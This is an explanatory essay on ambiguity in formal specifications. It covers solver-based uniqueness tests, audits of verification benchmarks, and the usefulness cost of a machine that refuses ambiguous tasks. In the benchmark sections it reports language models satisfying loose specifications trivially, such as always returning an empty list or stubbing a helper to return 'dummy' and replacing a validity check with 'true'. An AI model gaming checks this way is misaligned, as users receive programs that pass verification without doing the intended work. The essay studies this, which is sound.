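# Refusing Ambiguous Formal Tasks: The Cost in Usefulness and the Choice of Threshold

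## What makes a formal task ambiguous?

A formal task is stated in a language with exact semantics, so whether an answer satisfies it is a matter of fact. Logical formulas, systems of constraints and lists of input-output examples all qualify. Programmers give such tasks to constraint solvers, to program synthesizers (tools that write a program from a description of what it must do) and, increasingly, to language models whose code a proof checker then verifies. Even with exact semantics, several answers often satisfy the same task, each behaving differently. A machine can then pick one, guess which one the author meant, or refuse, meaning it returns no solution. How much useful work a refusing machine could still do depends first on what counts as ambiguity.

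The text of a formal task is its specification, which is easiest to reason about as a relation q(x, o) that holds when o is an acceptable output for input x. A precondition pre(x) marks the permitted inputs. Henniger, Chong and Amin (2026) give a five-line example in *Djinnlang*, a language in which people write only specifications and a language model writes the code. The example specifies the largest number in a list. Its precondition is that the list has at least one element, and its constraints are that the result r is in the list and that every element is at most r. Without the first constraint, any large enough number would pass, and without the second, any element would. Without the precondition, the empty list would be a permitted input with no acceptable output.

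A solution is a program p for which q(x, p(x)) holds on every permitted input x. *Completeness of Synthesis under Realizability Assumptions using Superposition* (2026) also requires the program to be computable, and calls a specification realizable if at least one such program exists. The computability requirement matters because a specification language can express relations that no program computes.

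An ambiguous specification has at least two solutions that give different outputs on some permitted input. Henniger and colleagues put the absence of ambiguity as a condition on the relation itself:

for all x, o₁, o₂: pre(x) ∧ q(x, o₁) ∧ q(x, o₂) ⟹ o₁ = o₂

and pair it with an existence condition:

for all x: pre(x) ⟹ there is an o with q(x, o)

If a specification has a solution, it has more than one exactly when some input has more than one acceptable output. Two solutions that differ at an input x give two acceptable outputs for x. Conversely, if x has two acceptable outputs, changing what any solution returns at x to another acceptable output gives a second solution. One such input is therefore enough to make the whole specification ambiguous.

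Lists of examples are the extreme case of ambiguity because they don't constrain inputs outside the list. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) discusses a request to remove duplicates from a list. This could mean keeping one copy of each number, which turns [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] into [1, 2, 3, 4], or dropping every number that repeats, which gives [1, 3, 4]. The example [1, 2, 3] → [1, 2, 3] is consistent with both interpretations, so it can't settle which one is meant.

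Older texts use "ambiguous" differently. *A Specifier's Introduction to Formal Methods* (Wing, 1990) defines a specification as unambiguous if it has exactly one meaning, where that meaning is a set of objects and may be large. By this definition, every well-formed specification in a proper formal language is unambiguous. To decide whether to refuse a task, a machine needs to answer the narrower question that Henniger and colleagues ask, which is whether the set leaves any choice about outputs.

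### Hours, minutes and seconds

In 2012 Kuncak, Mayer and colleagues, in *Software Synthesis Procedures*, described an extension to the compiler of the Scala programming language. The programmer writes constraints, and the compiler works out code that computes values satisfying them. Their first example splits a number of seconds, totsec, into hours h, minutes m and leftover seconds s:

h × 3600 + m × 60 + s = totsec, with 0 ≤ m ≤ 60 and 0 ≤ s ≤ 60

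The compiler produces code for these constraints but warns that they have multiple solutions for totsec = 0, and lists two: (0, 0, 0) and (−1, 59, 60). The second makes no sense as a time of day, but it does add up to zero seconds (−3600 + 3540 + 60 = 0). The compiler uses a logical solver to find two different outputs that both satisfy the constraints. A third solution, (−1, 60, 0), also satisfies them.

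The ambiguity comes from the sign ≤, which lets minutes and seconds reach 60, although on a clock they run from 0 to 59. Forbidding negative hours would not be enough, because an input of 60 would still allow both (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 60). Making the upper bounds strict, m < 60 and s < 60, removes the warning. For this compiler, the absence of warnings guarantees that every input has exactly one solution.

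Of any 3,600 consecutive inputs to the original specification, 119 (about 3.3%) have more than one acceptable output, and the rest have exactly one. By the definition, the whole specification is still ambiguous. A machine that refuses ambiguous specifications would therefore refuse to convert 3,599 seconds, which has only one acceptable output, because of a mistake that affects 3,600 seconds.

### Which differences count

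Two programs that return the same outputs can still differ in speed, memory use or internal structure. An equivalence standard determines which of these differences count. Wing describes such a standard formally as a function that sorts programs into classes, where programs in the same class count as equivalent. One such function might sort programs only by their behavior, and another only by which procedures call which.

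Whether a specification is ambiguous can depend on the standard for treating two programs as equivalent. Henniger and colleagues compare only outputs. They had two language models implement the same Sudoku specification, and both programs came with machine-checked proofs of correctness. On the hard puzzles, one optimized program took 0.13 seconds and the other 47.8. The specification is unambiguous if only outputs count, but ambiguous if running time counts too. Nearly every other specification would also be ambiguous by the second standard, because authors rarely write down how long a program should take. A machine that is to answer anything therefore seems to need a coarse standard. But such a standard can miss important differences, since, as Henniger and colleagues point out, a fully verified program can still leak a cryptographic key through its timing.

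### What ambiguity is not

Unlike an ambiguous specification, which accepts more than one output for some input, a contradictory one accepts none. In the same example from Kuncak and colleagues, adding the constraint 0 ≤ h < 24 to the repaired version makes the compiler warn that no solution exists for totsec = 86400, the number of seconds in a day. To remove the contradiction, the author must loosen a constraint or narrow the permitted inputs, rather than tighten the constraints as for ambiguity.

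Dang, Tan and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Can LLMs help find Ambiguities in Protocol Specifications?* They study the standards for 5G mobile networks, which combine a formal message syntax with procedures in English, and count how many next states the text allows when a given message arrives in a given state. One is correct, zero is a "gap", and two or more is a "fork". Their gaps occur where the standard gives no rule for the case. In a formal language, an omission has a different effect, because a missing constraint forbids nothing. In Djinnlang, for example, an "if" without an "else" allows any output when the condition fails. An omission that produces a gap in English therefore tends to produce a fork in logic, which is one reason to expect ambiguity in formal tasks whose authors forgot something.

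A task can be difficult without being ambiguous. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of mathematical statements written in the proof language Lean, gives 668 as the smallest size for which nobody knows whether one exists. "Does a Hadamard matrix of size 668 exist?" is unambiguous because it has exactly one correct answer, even though nobody has found it. "Produce a Hadamard matrix of size 668" can't have exactly one correct answer. If such a matrix exists, swapping its rows gives many others, and if none exists, the task is contradictory.

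These cases can be hard for a user to tell apart. When the language model in Djinnlang's toolchain finds neither a proof nor a counterexample, the programmer gets a timeout. Henniger and colleagues concede that the timeout looks the same whether the specification is unsatisfiable, the proof is hard, or the model is too weak, though none of the four programs they compiled ran into this.

For safety, the most important distinction is between an ambiguous specification and a clear one that means something its author did not want. In the earlier example of finding the largest number in a list, the author might type r ≤ x instead of x ≤ r. The only acceptable output for any non-empty list is then the smallest number, so existence and uniqueness both hold. A machine that refuses every ambiguous task will accept this one and return a program that is proved to meet the specification but finds the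 smallest number instead of the largest.

Such mistakes are common in practice, even among experts. *Formal Conjectures* reports fixes to 291 formal statements that did not match the intended mathematics. One defined a polynomial with only odd coefficients as one in which the coefficient of every power of the variable is odd. This definition was unambiguous, but no polynomial satisfied it, because all coefficients above a polynomial's degree are zero, which is even. The repaired hours-minutes-seconds specification has a milder version of the problem. For an input of −1, the only output it allows is (−1, 59, 59), which is probably not how anyone would want "one second ago" displayed. Refusing ambiguous tasks would not catch either mistake. Lahiri argues that only the user can finally say whether a specification is right, and a uniqueness check does not involve the user.

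### Oversight and deliberate freedom

A second solution is often not a mistake, though it has been in the cases so far. Wing observes that authors leave some things unspecified on purpose, to give the implementer freedom, and others unwittingly, because nobody can foresee every situation. Wing wants every omission to be deliberate, but also warns against constraining details that no user will ever observe. Someone who asks a route planner for any valid route from the station to the hospital has made no error by not naming the streets.

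In *Position*, an essay on natural and formal languages, Wagner, Rosensweig and Abend (2026) argue that the difference depends on the speaker. If the speaker has preferences about the open details, even unspoken ones, a wrong choice is a failure of communication, but if the speaker is indifferent, variation is acceptable by design. They also describe a middle case, in which people discover that they care about some property only after seeing a result they dislike. Asking these people in advance might not help much.

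Analyzing a specification cannot show whether the user cares which of the permitted answers they get. Kuncak and colleagues give a specification for splitting a set into two parts whose sizes differ by at most one. For six elements there are 20 ways to do this, counting which part comes first. A teacher dividing children into two teams may be happy with any of them. A doctor dividing patients into a treatment group and a control group could write exactly the same constraints, but would be badly served by a program that puts the first three patients on an alphabetical or age-ordered list into one group.

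A single specification can also contain both kinds of freedom. Lahiri reports one that a language model wrote for a function returning the common elements of two lists. It required every element of the result to appear in both inputs and forbade repetitions. Expert reviewers had labeled it "strong", yet the empty list always satisfies it. For the inputs [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], it accepts five outputs: the empty list, [2], [3], [2, 3] and [3, 2]. The corrected specification also requires every shared element to appear, which leaves only [2, 3] and [3, 2]. Allowing the empty list was surely an oversight. The order probably doesn't matter, but that judgment rests on knowing what people usually want from such a function, not on the logic of the specification.

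Deliberate freedom is hard to tell from a defect even when the text offers more clues. Dang and colleagues gave frontier language models whole 5G standards without the step-by-step procedure they had designed for finding defects. In about a third of the resulting findings, the models mistook freedom that the standard grants on purpose for a defect. Those standards are partly in English, where a word like "may" can signal permission. A bare formula usually has no such word, unless its language provides one.

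### Three defaults

A machine that finds several non-equivalent solutions needs a standing policy, and there are three basic ones.

A system given an ambiguous task can pick any solution the text permits. Kuncak and colleagues' compiler does this for sets, making the choice when it generates the code. This policy suits the teacher and requires no knowledge of people, but it is only as safe as the worst permitted solution. If the machine making the choice is untrusted, it may return that solution.

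A system can guess the intended solution. This is the usual practice in programming by example. Synthesizers rank the candidate programs and prefer the "simplest" or the "most likely", according to *From Provable Correctness to Probabilistic Generation* (2025), a review of the field. Language models also guess. For example, when asked to remove duplicates, they typically keep one copy of each number. Lahiri attributes this choice to patterns in the training data, not to what the particular user wants.

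Or it can refuse, as Djinnlang does with any function whose uniqueness the language model cannot prove.

Some AI safety researchers want a capable system that does not model people. A designer with that goal should avoid having the system guess what a task's author meant, because the guess is only as good as the system's model of authors. Picking an interpretation at random requires no such model, but the author may get one they didn't intend. Refusing also requires no such model, and it returns the choice to the author, the only person who can say whether it matters.

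## How common are formal specifications with more than one solution?

A machine that refuses every ambiguous formal task loses more work the more common such tasks are. Many people believe that nearly all formal tasks are ambiguous. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) states in a footnote that, in practice, a specification is always more abstract than any program that satisfies it, and so admits more behaviors. If that were true of outputs, the machine would answer almost nothing.

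Recent audits suggest that roughly one in ten specifications in programming benchmarks is looser than its author intended. Many of the others allow exactly one output for every input. But some kinds of task nearly always have several solutions, which is often acceptable.

### Too weak and too strong

The papers that measure this define "sound" and "complete" in two opposite ways. Lahiri and *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) call a specification sound if it accepts correct behavior and complete if it rejects wrong outputs. Wang and colleagues and *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) swap the two words. An "incomplete" specification in one paper can therefore have the same defect as an "unsound" one in another.

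It is clearer to call a specification too weak if it accepts an output it should reject, and too strong if it rejects an output it should accept. A specification that accepts a wrong output as well as the right one for the same input is both too weak and ambiguous. But an ambiguous specification is not too weak if its author is happy with every output it allows.

The definition of a wrong output also differs between papers. Huang and colleagues count an output as wrong if an existing program would not return it. Wang and colleagues use a reference specification, and Agarwal and colleagues use the verdicts of a programming contest's automatic checker, which can accept several answers to one problem.

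### What the audits counted

*A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) collected 12,504 formal specifications in Lean, Dafny and Verus (the last two are tools that check programs against specifications largely automatically). Language models had to write a program for each specification and prove that the program met it. The researchers then read five randomly chosen successes for each language and data source, about 120 in all. Roughly 9% of the specifications were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations from a different language.

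That sample contains only tasks the models solved, and a weak specification is easier to satisfy. So 9% may be too high for the benchmark as a whole.

*Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) examined a smaller benchmark much more closely. CLEVER has 161 short programming problems, each with an English description and a human-written reference specification in Lean. Three AI agents, built on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5, wrote their own specifications from the English and then tried to prove them equivalent to the references. When a proof was impossible, the agent had to argue that the reference was wrong, that its own version was wrong, or that both were defensible readings.

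The result was 80 flawed references out of 161. CLEVER's own authors reviewed the findings one by one and accepted them all. The list comes from Claude's runs, but the other two agents, whose verdicts did not feed into it, also blamed the benchmark on 77 of the 81 entries it marks as flawed. (The extra entry has a faulty helper function, not a faulty specification.)

That half includes specifications with other faults, so it is not the share that are ambiguous. The largest group of coding slips, 15 problems, comes from writing "and" where the author meant "if … then". For example, an author who means "if the list is non-empty, the result is its largest element" might write "the list is non-empty and the result is its largest element". No output can make that true for an empty list, so the specification is contradictory, and a machine would fail on it whatever its policy on ambiguity. Another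 21 problems describe the wrong behavior altogether, and these may or may not allow more than one output.

Sosso and colleagues classify four types of defect as weakening: missing constraints, missing clauses for special cases, trivially true alternatives, and trivially true existence claims. Together these affect 17 entries, or 11% of the benchmark. They inferred the weakening from the type of defect and did not check each entry. The count probably misses some cases, since missing parentheses can also leave a constraint with no effect. An earlier automated test of CLEVER, which they cite, flagged 16 entries (10%) because the conditions on the output were too loose.

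The same data give a rough idea of how much looking only at successes distorts the share of weakened entries. Claude produced a verified program for 13 of the 17 weakened entries, but for only 21 of the other 64 flawed ones. Weakened entries make up 12.5% of its 104 successes, compared with 11% of the whole benchmark. The distortion is small here because Claude solved most of the problems. The models that Bursuc and colleagues tested solved only 8% of the same 161, so the distortion could be larger in their figures.

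These estimates of 9%, 10% and 11% are close, but they aren't independent. Two of them are based on the same 161 problems, and CLEVER is also one of the sources of the larger benchmark.

### How a specification ends up too weak

The simplest defect is a missing constraint. One specification in the vericoding benchmark is for convolution, an operation that combines two lists by multiplying and adding their entries. Convolving [1, 2] with [3, 4] gives [3, 10, 8]. The specification requires only that the result have the right length, so for this input it accepts any three numbers, including three zeros.

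Another specification is meant to sort a list and remove repeats. It requires that a number appear in the result exactly when it appears in the input and occurs once in the result. A number left out of the result occurs there zero times, so leaving it out never breaks the rule. The specification therefore accepts any sorted selection of the input's distinct numbers. The correct answer for its test case has six numbers, so the specification accepts 2⁶ = 64 different lists for that input. A language model found the shortest program that satisfies the specification for every input, which is to always return the empty list. Bursuc and colleagues print the program with its proof.

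Vacuous clauses look like constraints but exclude little or nothing. Sosso and colleagues describe specifications that join two alternatives with "or", where one alternative is "the result is empty exactly when the list is empty". For a non-empty list, every non-empty result satisfies that alternative, and therefore the whole specification, regardless of what the other alternative requires.

Specifications also go wrong when they rely on undefined helper functions. The convolution task declares a helper for computing the sums, but leaves its body blank and never uses it in the constraint. In another task, the rules for valid input depend on a line-splitting function that also has no body. When a language model translated this task into Verus, it made the function always return the word "dummy" and replaced the whole test for valid input with "true". Bursuc and colleagues count 49 blank definitions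 across their 62 Lean tasks on arithmetic with very large numbers.

Wang and colleagues provide a similar breakdown for Verus. They used five warning signs to pick 61 suspicious reference specifications out of 762, and two judges and an expert then compared each with its program. The reviewers marked 36 as probably defective: 20 lacked a guarantee, 6 were vacuous, 7 stated a condition wrongly, and 3 concerned properties that Verus specifications cannot express. If the labels are right, this suggests that at least about 5% of the 762 are defective. The proportion among the 61 can't be used to estimate the overall rate, because those specifications were chosen for looking suspicious.

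One of the 20 specifications is for finding the smallest number in an array, but it doesn't require the result to be in the array. According to a comment in the file, the translation from Dafny caused this omission. All 11 verified specifications that language models wrote for this task included the requirement.

### Testing with wrong outputs

Auditing specifications by hand is slow, so several groups instead test whether a specification rejects outputs known to be wrong. Huang and colleagues run a program on an input, record the output and alter it. If the specification permits the input and accepts both the original and the altered output, it is ambiguous. They built this test to train models to write tighter specifications.

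One case is a function that searches a list for an item and returns true or false. The human-written reference specification requires the item to be in the list if the function returns true, but requires nothing if it returns false. A program that always returns false therefore satisfies it. Of eight altered outputs, the specification rejects the two that are wrongly true and accepts the six that are wrongly false. Replacing "if" with "if and only if" makes it reject all six and leaves exactly one acceptable output for every input.

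The average scores are harder to interpret. On a set of 232 longer Dafny programs, specifications by GPT-5.1 rejected 19.6% of the altered outputs, and those by a small model that Huang and colleagues had trained for the purpose rejected 24.3%. But only about one in ten of these specifications passed the verifier, so the scores mix loose specifications with ones that don't work at all. In addition, a language model chose the altered outputs to get past loose specifications.

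Wang and colleagues report a much more favorable result. In their study, the 7,081 model-written specifications that Verus accepted reject 95.8% of wrong outputs on average. But an output enters the test suite only if the reference specification rejects it, so the suite cannot detect looseness that the reference shares. Suites with only a few test cases can also miss other loose specifications. When the researchers deleted one guarantee from each of 224 specifications, the suites did not detect the change in 58 cases, about a quarter. For 31% of the accepted specifications, Verus could not prove that they were at least as strict as the reference, although a failed proof is weaker evidence of looseness than a wrong output that the specification accepts.

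The contest problems used by Agarwal and colleagues come with better wrong answers, because these are mistakes made by competitors' programs. On the website Codeforces, competitors can try to break each other's programs with specially designed inputs, which produce the wrong outputs. The benchmark has 581 problems, with an average of 55 wrong outputs each. Models wrote specifications from the English problem statements, and the researchers checked them first against valid inputs and correct outputs, then also against invalid inputs and wrong outputs.

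Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 82.4% to 77.8% with the added tests, Claude Opus 4.6's from 58.7% to 51.1%, and GPT-5.3-Codex's from 76.6% to 57.8%. Of the specifications that accepted everything they should, between 6% and 25%, depending on the model, also accepted something they shouldn't. Some of these accepted an invalid input but no wrong output, so the share that is ambiguous is lower.

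The same study provides evidence against the idea that nearly every specification is ambiguous. GPT-5.3-Codex failed to write a correct specification for about 245 of the problems, but at least 187 of these have exactly one correct output for every input, so a faithful specification of any of them would allow only that output. These 187 problems alone make up nearly a third of the benchmark, and the full share with unique outputs is probably higher. However, contest problems are more likely than most to have a single right answer, because that makes them easier to grade.

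### Tasks given as examples

The belief that ambiguity is common is close to a theorem for tasks specified by input-output examples, because the examples leave the output for every unlisted input open. If the list omits any permitted input, and any program that fits the examples counts as a solution, the task is ambiguous.

A function with four yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no output has 16 possible input combinations. Ten different examples leave six combinations uncovered. The output for each of those six can independently be yes or no, so 2⁶ = 64 functions fit the examples. Only the full table of 16 examples leaves a single function. With 20 yes-or-no inputs, the full table has more than a million rows.

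Practical tools search only a limited language of programs. FlashFill, the Microsoft Excel feature that completes a column from one or two examples, does this, as does FlashMeta, a later framework for building such tools. The number of programs that fit the examples is then finite or at least manageable, but it still grows exponentially with the length of the output.

The reason is visible in a toy version of such a language. Suppose a program builds its output by joining pieces, where each piece is either fixed text or a stretch copied from the input. The start and end of a copied stretch are each given as a position, counted from the left or from the right. Now give it one example:

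"Ada Lovelace" → "Lovelace"

The output has eight letters and seven gaps between them. A program can cut at each gap or not, which gives 2⁷ = 128 ways to divide the word. Each piece can then arise in at least five ways: as fixed text, or copied with one of four combinations of left and right counting. For an output of n letters and k ways to produce each piece, the total is

k × (1 + k)ⁿ⁻¹

With n = 8 and k = 5, at least 1,399,680 programs fit this one example. Each additional letter multiplies the number by six.

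Many of these programs behave identically, since joining the fixed texts "Love" and "lace" is the same as writing "Lovelace". One way to count behaviors is to consider only programs that build the word letter by letter, with each letter either fixed, copied from a position counted from the left, or copied from a position counted from the right. There are 3⁸ = 6,561 of them. On a new input of 13 different characters, none of which occurs in "Lovelace", each returns a different output, so they differ in behavior and not just in how they are written.

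A second example, "Alan Turing" → "Turing", eliminates all 6,561 candidates, because each of them produces eight letters. But a useful language also has to describe positions by what surrounds them, such as "after a space", and this adds new candidates that fit both examples. One returns everything after the first space, and another returns everything after the last. Given "Ada King Lovelace", the first returns "King Lovelace" and the second returns "Lovelace", and the user's two examples don't show which is wanted.

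### When many solutions are harmless

In some tasks, one solution almost always means many. The set-splitting specification of Kuncak and colleagues, which asks for two parts whose sizes differ by at most one, is the clearest case. The number of acceptable outputs for a set of n elements is

C(n, n/2) if n is even, and 2 × C(n, (n−1)/2) if n is odd

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k elements from n. A set of 20 elements has 184,756 splits, and a class of 30 pupils has 155,117,520. Only the empty set has a unique split.

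The cause is symmetry. The constraints restrict sizes and membership but don't single out any particular element, so every constraint still holds if an element of one part is exchanged with an element of the other. The same is true of seating plans, schedules for interchangeable workers and map colorings. To make such a specification unambiguous, its author would have to invent a rule, such as putting the smallest numbers in the first part, whose only purpose is to exclude the other answers.

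None of the 155 million splits is wrong for the teacher's two teams, but some splits are wrong for the doctor's treatment groups, so symmetry in a specification doesn't guarantee that every solution is acceptable. Because a symmetric specification nearly always has a second solution, a machine learns almost nothing by finding one.

The number of acceptable outputs is also a poor guide to harm. Another vericoding specification requires the sum of two binary numbers, written with the lowest digit first. It fixes the value of the result but not its length, so the output for 1 + 1 can be 01 followed by any number of zeros, all of which represent two. The faulty search specification allows only two outputs, true and false, but one of them is wrong.

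Lahiri scores a specification by the fraction of altered outputs it rejects. He doesn't require it to reject all of them, because one input may have several valid outputs. A score below 100% can therefore mean either that the specification is defective or that it rightly allows more than one output.

### Which differences make "nearly every" true

Whether the belief is right depends largely on the equivalence standard. If running time counts, every specification that has a solution has infinitely many, except the rare one that fixes the running time exactly. Adding a loop that does nothing a thousand times, or a million, to a program that satisfies the specification creates a different solution with the same outputs. If memory use counts, adding unused memory has the same effect. Under this standard, a machine that refuses ambiguous tasks would refuse almost every task, however carefully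 the author wrote the specification.

If only outputs count, the belief is false for ordinary, finished specifications. Huang and colleagues give a specification for finding the largest number in an array. It adds a third clause to the two constraints of the earlier example, requiring the result to be −1 if the array is empty, so exactly one output is acceptable for any array.

A still coarser standard ignores order and notation, so [2, 3] and [3, 2] count as the same answer. This removes some of the ambiguity found by exact comparison. The table applies all three standards to specifications from this section and to Lahiri's corrected specification for the common elements of two lists.

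| Specification | Outputs and running time | Exact outputs | Outputs, ignoring order and notation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest number, all three clauses | Many solutions | One | One |
| Search for an item, "if and only if" | Many | One | One |
| Common elements, corrected | Many | Many | One |
| Sum of two binary numbers | Many | Many | One |
| Convolution, length only | Many | Many | Many |
| Balanced split of a set | Many | Many | Many |

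The last column separates the cases better than the others, but it still puts the convolution, which is badly broken, next to the split, which may be just what its author wanted. Someone also has to decide which differences to ignore, such as order, which matters for sorting but not for finding common elements.

CLEVER shows that competent authors disagree about what a specification should pin down. In 13 of its entries, the reference specification was sound but no specification that Claude wrote matched it, because both were reasonable readings of the English. Sosso and colleagues assigned causes to such mismatches across all of Claude's runs, making 142 assignments in total. Of these, 37 concerned conditions on the output, such as whether a list must be in a particular order or a number must have no leading zeros. Another 73 concerned the edge of the permitted inputs. For example, one author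 leaves the behavior on negative numbers open while another specifies it. Whether the open version is ambiguous depends on whether negative numbers were permitted.

### How much of the ambiguity is harmful

The best-supported figure comes from the audits, in which one in ten of all specifications were too weak. This doesn't give the share of ambiguous specifications whose extra solutions would do damage. Calculating that share would also require a count of the specifications that have several solutions and are fine. The audits were searches for defects and didn't include that count.

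How much of the ambiguity is harmful depends on the kind of task. When the intended result is a single value, as with a maximum, a search or most of the contest problems, any second output is an error, so practically all the ambiguity is harmful. When the task is to find any arrangement that meets certain conditions, most of the ambiguity is probably harmless. When the task is specified by a handful of examples, most of the programs that fit them are wrong for some users, though a user who only needs a few similar inputs may never notice. The overall share of harmful ambiguity therefore depends on the mix of tasks people would give such a machine, which nobody appears to have measured.

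Nobody seems to have run the direct experiment, which would take formal tasks from real use, find those with two acceptable outputs, show both to the person who wrote the task, and ask whether either is wrong. CLEVER comes closest with a review of the flaws in its own benchmark, but that review covered specifications that somebody had already flagged. Almost all the evidence also comes from short, self-contained functions with textbook answers. No comparable count exists for specifications of whole systems, whose writers deliberately leave far more open.

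## Can a machine detect that a specification has several solutions?

A machine that refuses ambiguous tasks must first detect which tasks are ambiguous. For many specifications, it can do this with one query to a logical solver (a program that looks for values that make a formula true), but no method gives an answer for every specification.

### Copying the specification

Kuncak and colleagues build the question out of the specification itself, which is how their compiler found the two readings of zero seconds in the hours-minutes-seconds example. Call the specification F, its input a and its output x. The compiler makes a second copy of F with the same input but a new output variable, y, and asks a solver whether this formula can be true:

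F ∧ F[x := y] ∧ x ≠ y

Here F[x := y] means F with y written in place of x. The formula is true when x and y are different and both are acceptable outputs for the same input. If the solver finds such values, the machine has an input and two acceptable outputs for it. If the solver proves that no such values exist, no input has more than one acceptable output.

Suppose an author wants half of a whole number, rounded down, and writes two constraints:

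2x ≤ a
a ≤ 2x + 2

The copy adds 2y ≤ a and a ≤ 2y + 2. The solver can then answer a = 4, x = 1, y = 2, which satisfies all four constraints. The mistake is the final 2, which should be a 1. After the correction, the formula can't be true. If x and y differ, one is larger, say y, so y is at least x + 1. Then 2y is at least 2x + 2, which is more than a, but the copy requires 2y ≤ a.

This argument relies on x and y being whole numbers. If the output could be a fraction, an input of 7 would allow both 3 and 3.5.

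A contradictory specification also passes the test, so Kuncak and colleagues' compiler checks separately that a solution exists.

The test also compares outputs rather than programs, which matters when the machine can write only certain programs. *Synthesiz3 This* (Hozzová and Bjørner, 2025), a paper on program synthesis, gives an example with two inputs, a and b, that are known to differ. The output must not equal b, and the program can only return one of its inputs, so the only correct program returns a. But if any third value exists, the test reports it as a rival, even though no allowed program could return it.

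People can also miss rival solutions that the test would find. One of Hozzová and Bjørner's benchmark tasks is to choose from two items so that the total weight is as large as possible without exceeding a given capacity. They list it among the tasks with a unique solution. But if both items weigh 5 and the capacity is 5, either item is a correct choice, and the program they print takes the first.

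### Where the test always finishes

In propositional logic, every variable is either true or false, so a machine could in principle try every combination. For a specification with 20 input bits and 10 output bits, the test has 40 bits (20 for the input and 10 for each of the two outputs being compared), which gives about 1.1 trillion combinations. Modern solvers usually skip nearly all of them, but no known method is fast on every formula.

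Deciding whether a specification has a second solution is at least as hard as deciding whether a formula can be true. For any formula G over the input bits, we can write a specification for a one-bit output where 0 is always allowed, and 1 is also allowed when the input makes G true. This specification has a second solution exactly when some input makes G true.

The worst case is less bad than many researchers believed until recently. The exponential time hypothesis held that solving 3-SAT, a standard form of the problem, takes time 2 to the power of cn for n variables, where c is some fixed positive number. In October 2026, OpenAI refuted it. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post, the exponent in OpenAI's algorithm grows only like

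n × log log n / √(log n)

Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another algorithm that refutes the hypothesis. Both algorithms also count solutions, so a machine could use either one to find how many outputs are acceptable for a fixed input.

This doesn't yet make the test faster in practice. If the constant hidden in OpenAI's bound were 1 and the logarithms were to base 2, the exponent would be at least n for every n from 16 to 65,536, so the bound would be no better than that for trying every combination. Ryan Williams, a complexity theorist at MIT, calls it "still a theoretical result" in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026).

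The test also always finishes for linear integer arithmetic, which allows addition, comparison and multiplication by fixed numbers. The halving example uses only these operations. If the formula contains no phrases like "for every number" or "there is a number", the problem is NP-complete, as it is for propositional logic. Such phrases make the worst-case time grow at least doubly exponentially with the length of the formula.

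Multiplying two unknowns removes the guarantee, because no algorithm can decide all such constraints. Sometimes the machine can avoid the problem by waiting for the program's input. One of Kuncak and colleagues' examples converts a position in a list into three coordinates in a block. The constraints multiply the block's dimensions by the unknown coordinates, but they become linear once the dimensions are known. Limiting all numbers to a fixed size, such as 64 bits, also avoids the problem. The test then reduces to propositional logic, though the formulas can be very large.

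### Padoa's method and Beth's theorem

Around 1900, the Italian logician Alessandro Padoa used the same comparison of two copies to show that some concepts can't be defined in terms of others. *Interpolation in First-Order Logic* (ten Cate and Comer, 2025) gives the example of "tallest" and "taller than". Anyone who knows who is taller than whom can define the tallest person as the one nobody is taller than.

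But "taller than" can't be defined in terms of "tallest". Suppose Ann is the tallest of three people. The full order could be Ann, Ben, Cal or Ann, Cal, Ben. Both orders fit the rules for the two concepts and have the same tallest person, but Ben is taller than Cal in only one of them. In a specification, "tallest" would be the input, "taller than" would be the output, and the two orders would be different solutions for the same input.

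Padoa's method shows that a definition is impossible whenever such a pair exists. In 1953, the Dutch logician Evert Beth proved the converse for first-order logic, the standard logic of "and", "not", "for all" and "there exists". If no such pair exists, the axioms fix the output implicitly, and a formula defines it explicitly in terms of the input.

One proof of Beth's theorem shows where the definition comes from. Take a specification with two true-or-false inputs, a and b, and three constraints on the output x:

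x → a
x → b
(a ∧ b) → x

The proof begins by copying the constraints with y in place of x. Because the output is unique, the two copies together guarantee that if x is true, y is true. By Craig's interpolation theorem, whenever one statement implies another, some intermediate statement follows from the first, implies the second, and uses only the vocabulary they share. The two copies share only a and b, and here the intermediate statement is "a and b", which follows from x and implies y. Since y is x under another name, x is true exactly when a and b are both true.

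A proof of uniqueness can therefore also yield a solution. *The Boolean Solution Problem from the Perspective of Predicate Logic* (2017) states that if a formula determines each of its several unknowns, interpolation constructs a solution. Software can do the same in propositional logic. Soos and Meel's *Arjun* (2021) describes how Slivovsky extracts definitions from a solver's proof that no two rival solutions exist.

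The tool Arjun uses Padoa's method, among other techniques, to find a small set of variables that determines the others. This speeds up programs that count a formula's solutions. With Arjun, one such program finished 1,596 of 1,896 benchmark formulas within 5,000 seconds each, 387 more than without it. This suggests that the test is practical for many large formulas.

Beth's theorem does not guarantee a usable program. Ten Cate and Comer report that no computable function limits how long the intermediate statement has to be, so a short specification can have an enormous definition. The theorem also fails when only finite structures are allowed, and most data that programs handle is finite. Ten Cate and Comer give the example of finite trees in which every branching point has two children and all the leaves are the same distance from the root. A specification can use an arbitrary ordering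 of the points to state whether that distance is even. The answer is unique because it is the same for every ordering, but no first-order formula about the tree alone defines it.

### Why no test works for every specification

Let M be any computer program that takes no input. A complete run of M is a record of every step from its start until it stops, which can be encoded as a positive whole number. Consider a specification that accepts only 0 and the code of a complete run of M.

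A program can check any candidate output. It always accepts 0, and it decodes any other number and compares each step with M's instructions. If M never stops, it has no complete run, so 0 is the only acceptable output. If M stops, the code of its run is also acceptable. The specification therefore has exactly one solution if and only if M never stops.

A uniqueness test that worked for every specification would therefore decide whether any given program ever stops. No algorithm can do that, a result that goes back to Alan Turing's 1936 work. A similar construction replaces the run with a whole-number solution of a polynomial equation and needs only addition and multiplication, so multiplying unknowns is enough to lose the guarantee.

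Since 0 always satisfies this specification, the only hard part is finding out whether there is another solution. A machine could satisfy it by always returning 0, but one that refuses ambiguous tasks might never answer, because it would first have to establish that 0 is the only solution.

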